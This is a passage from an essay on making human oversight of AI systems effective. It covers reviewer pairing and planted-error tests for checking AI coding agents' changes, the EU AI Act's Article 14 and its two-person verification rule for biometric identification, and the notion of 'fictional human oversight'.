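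Pairing a newcomer with an engineer who knows the system on every shift would double the cost of supervision. Pairing them once or twice a week would cost less. The newcomer should note her concerns before hearing her colleague's view, as in a judgment-first protocol. She might ask why an apparently useless table still exists, which could lead someone to write down a reason that only one engineer knew. The experienced engineer should answer with evidence where possible, because "we've always done it that way" would pass on her own blind spot.

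Choosing shift engineers from a small, stable group would require almost no extra resources. If reviewers do become useful by their third look at the same code, six engineers who keep returning to the project should do better than thirty who each see it once. The Microsoft figures suggest this, but Turzo and Bosu's results give reason not to expect a large gain.

The company could measure how well these steps work by planting errors. Some should be visible in the diff, and others should contradict only a fact in the case file or in an engineer's memory. If engineers caught most of the first kind and few of the second, they would need better access to the facts more than another training course. A small test gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If an engineer caught 12 of 20 planted errors, the rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. The company should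 also count false alarms, and run the test on a separate copy of the system so that missed errors do no harm.

A sensible starting point would be a case file that people keep, a short overlap between shifts, and someone responsible for permanent changes. Random checks and planted errors could then show whether the arrangement is failing. Nobody has tested this combination, and a company whose agent makes only small, reversible changes could reasonably do less.

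### What Article 14 requires

European law will require human oversight of some AI systems but gives little guidance on how reviewers should learn the case. Article 14 of the AI Act covers only high-risk systems, and a coding agent would not normally count as one just because it writes software. The article does not yet apply. The high-risk rules begin on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The National Law Review reports that Annex III covers uses in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment, and that an amendment in July 2026 postponed its start date from August 2, 2026.

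The strictest rule concerns certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. The European Commission's text prohibits acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The Act's preamble, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to work for the same organization and one of them to be the system's operator.

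When two people verify a match separately, the second should be less likely to simply follow the first. But they still rely on the same information if both compare the same camera image with the same stored photograph. If someone has attached the wrong name to that photograph, both can compare the images correctly and still confirm the wrong name.

Article 14 does not mention knowledge of the individual case or require anyone to give overseers facts about it from another source. It also has no rule about handoffs or who writes the summary for the next reviewer. A provider might read the article's general duty to make oversight effective as including these things, since the preamble refers to helping overseers make informed decisions.

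Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a person formally supervises a system but lacks the practical capacity to judge it independently. They recommend, among other measures, a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions and access to the primary evidence. The doctor who receives the AI's summary on Monday would then be able to open the note about the telephone call and have enough time to read it.
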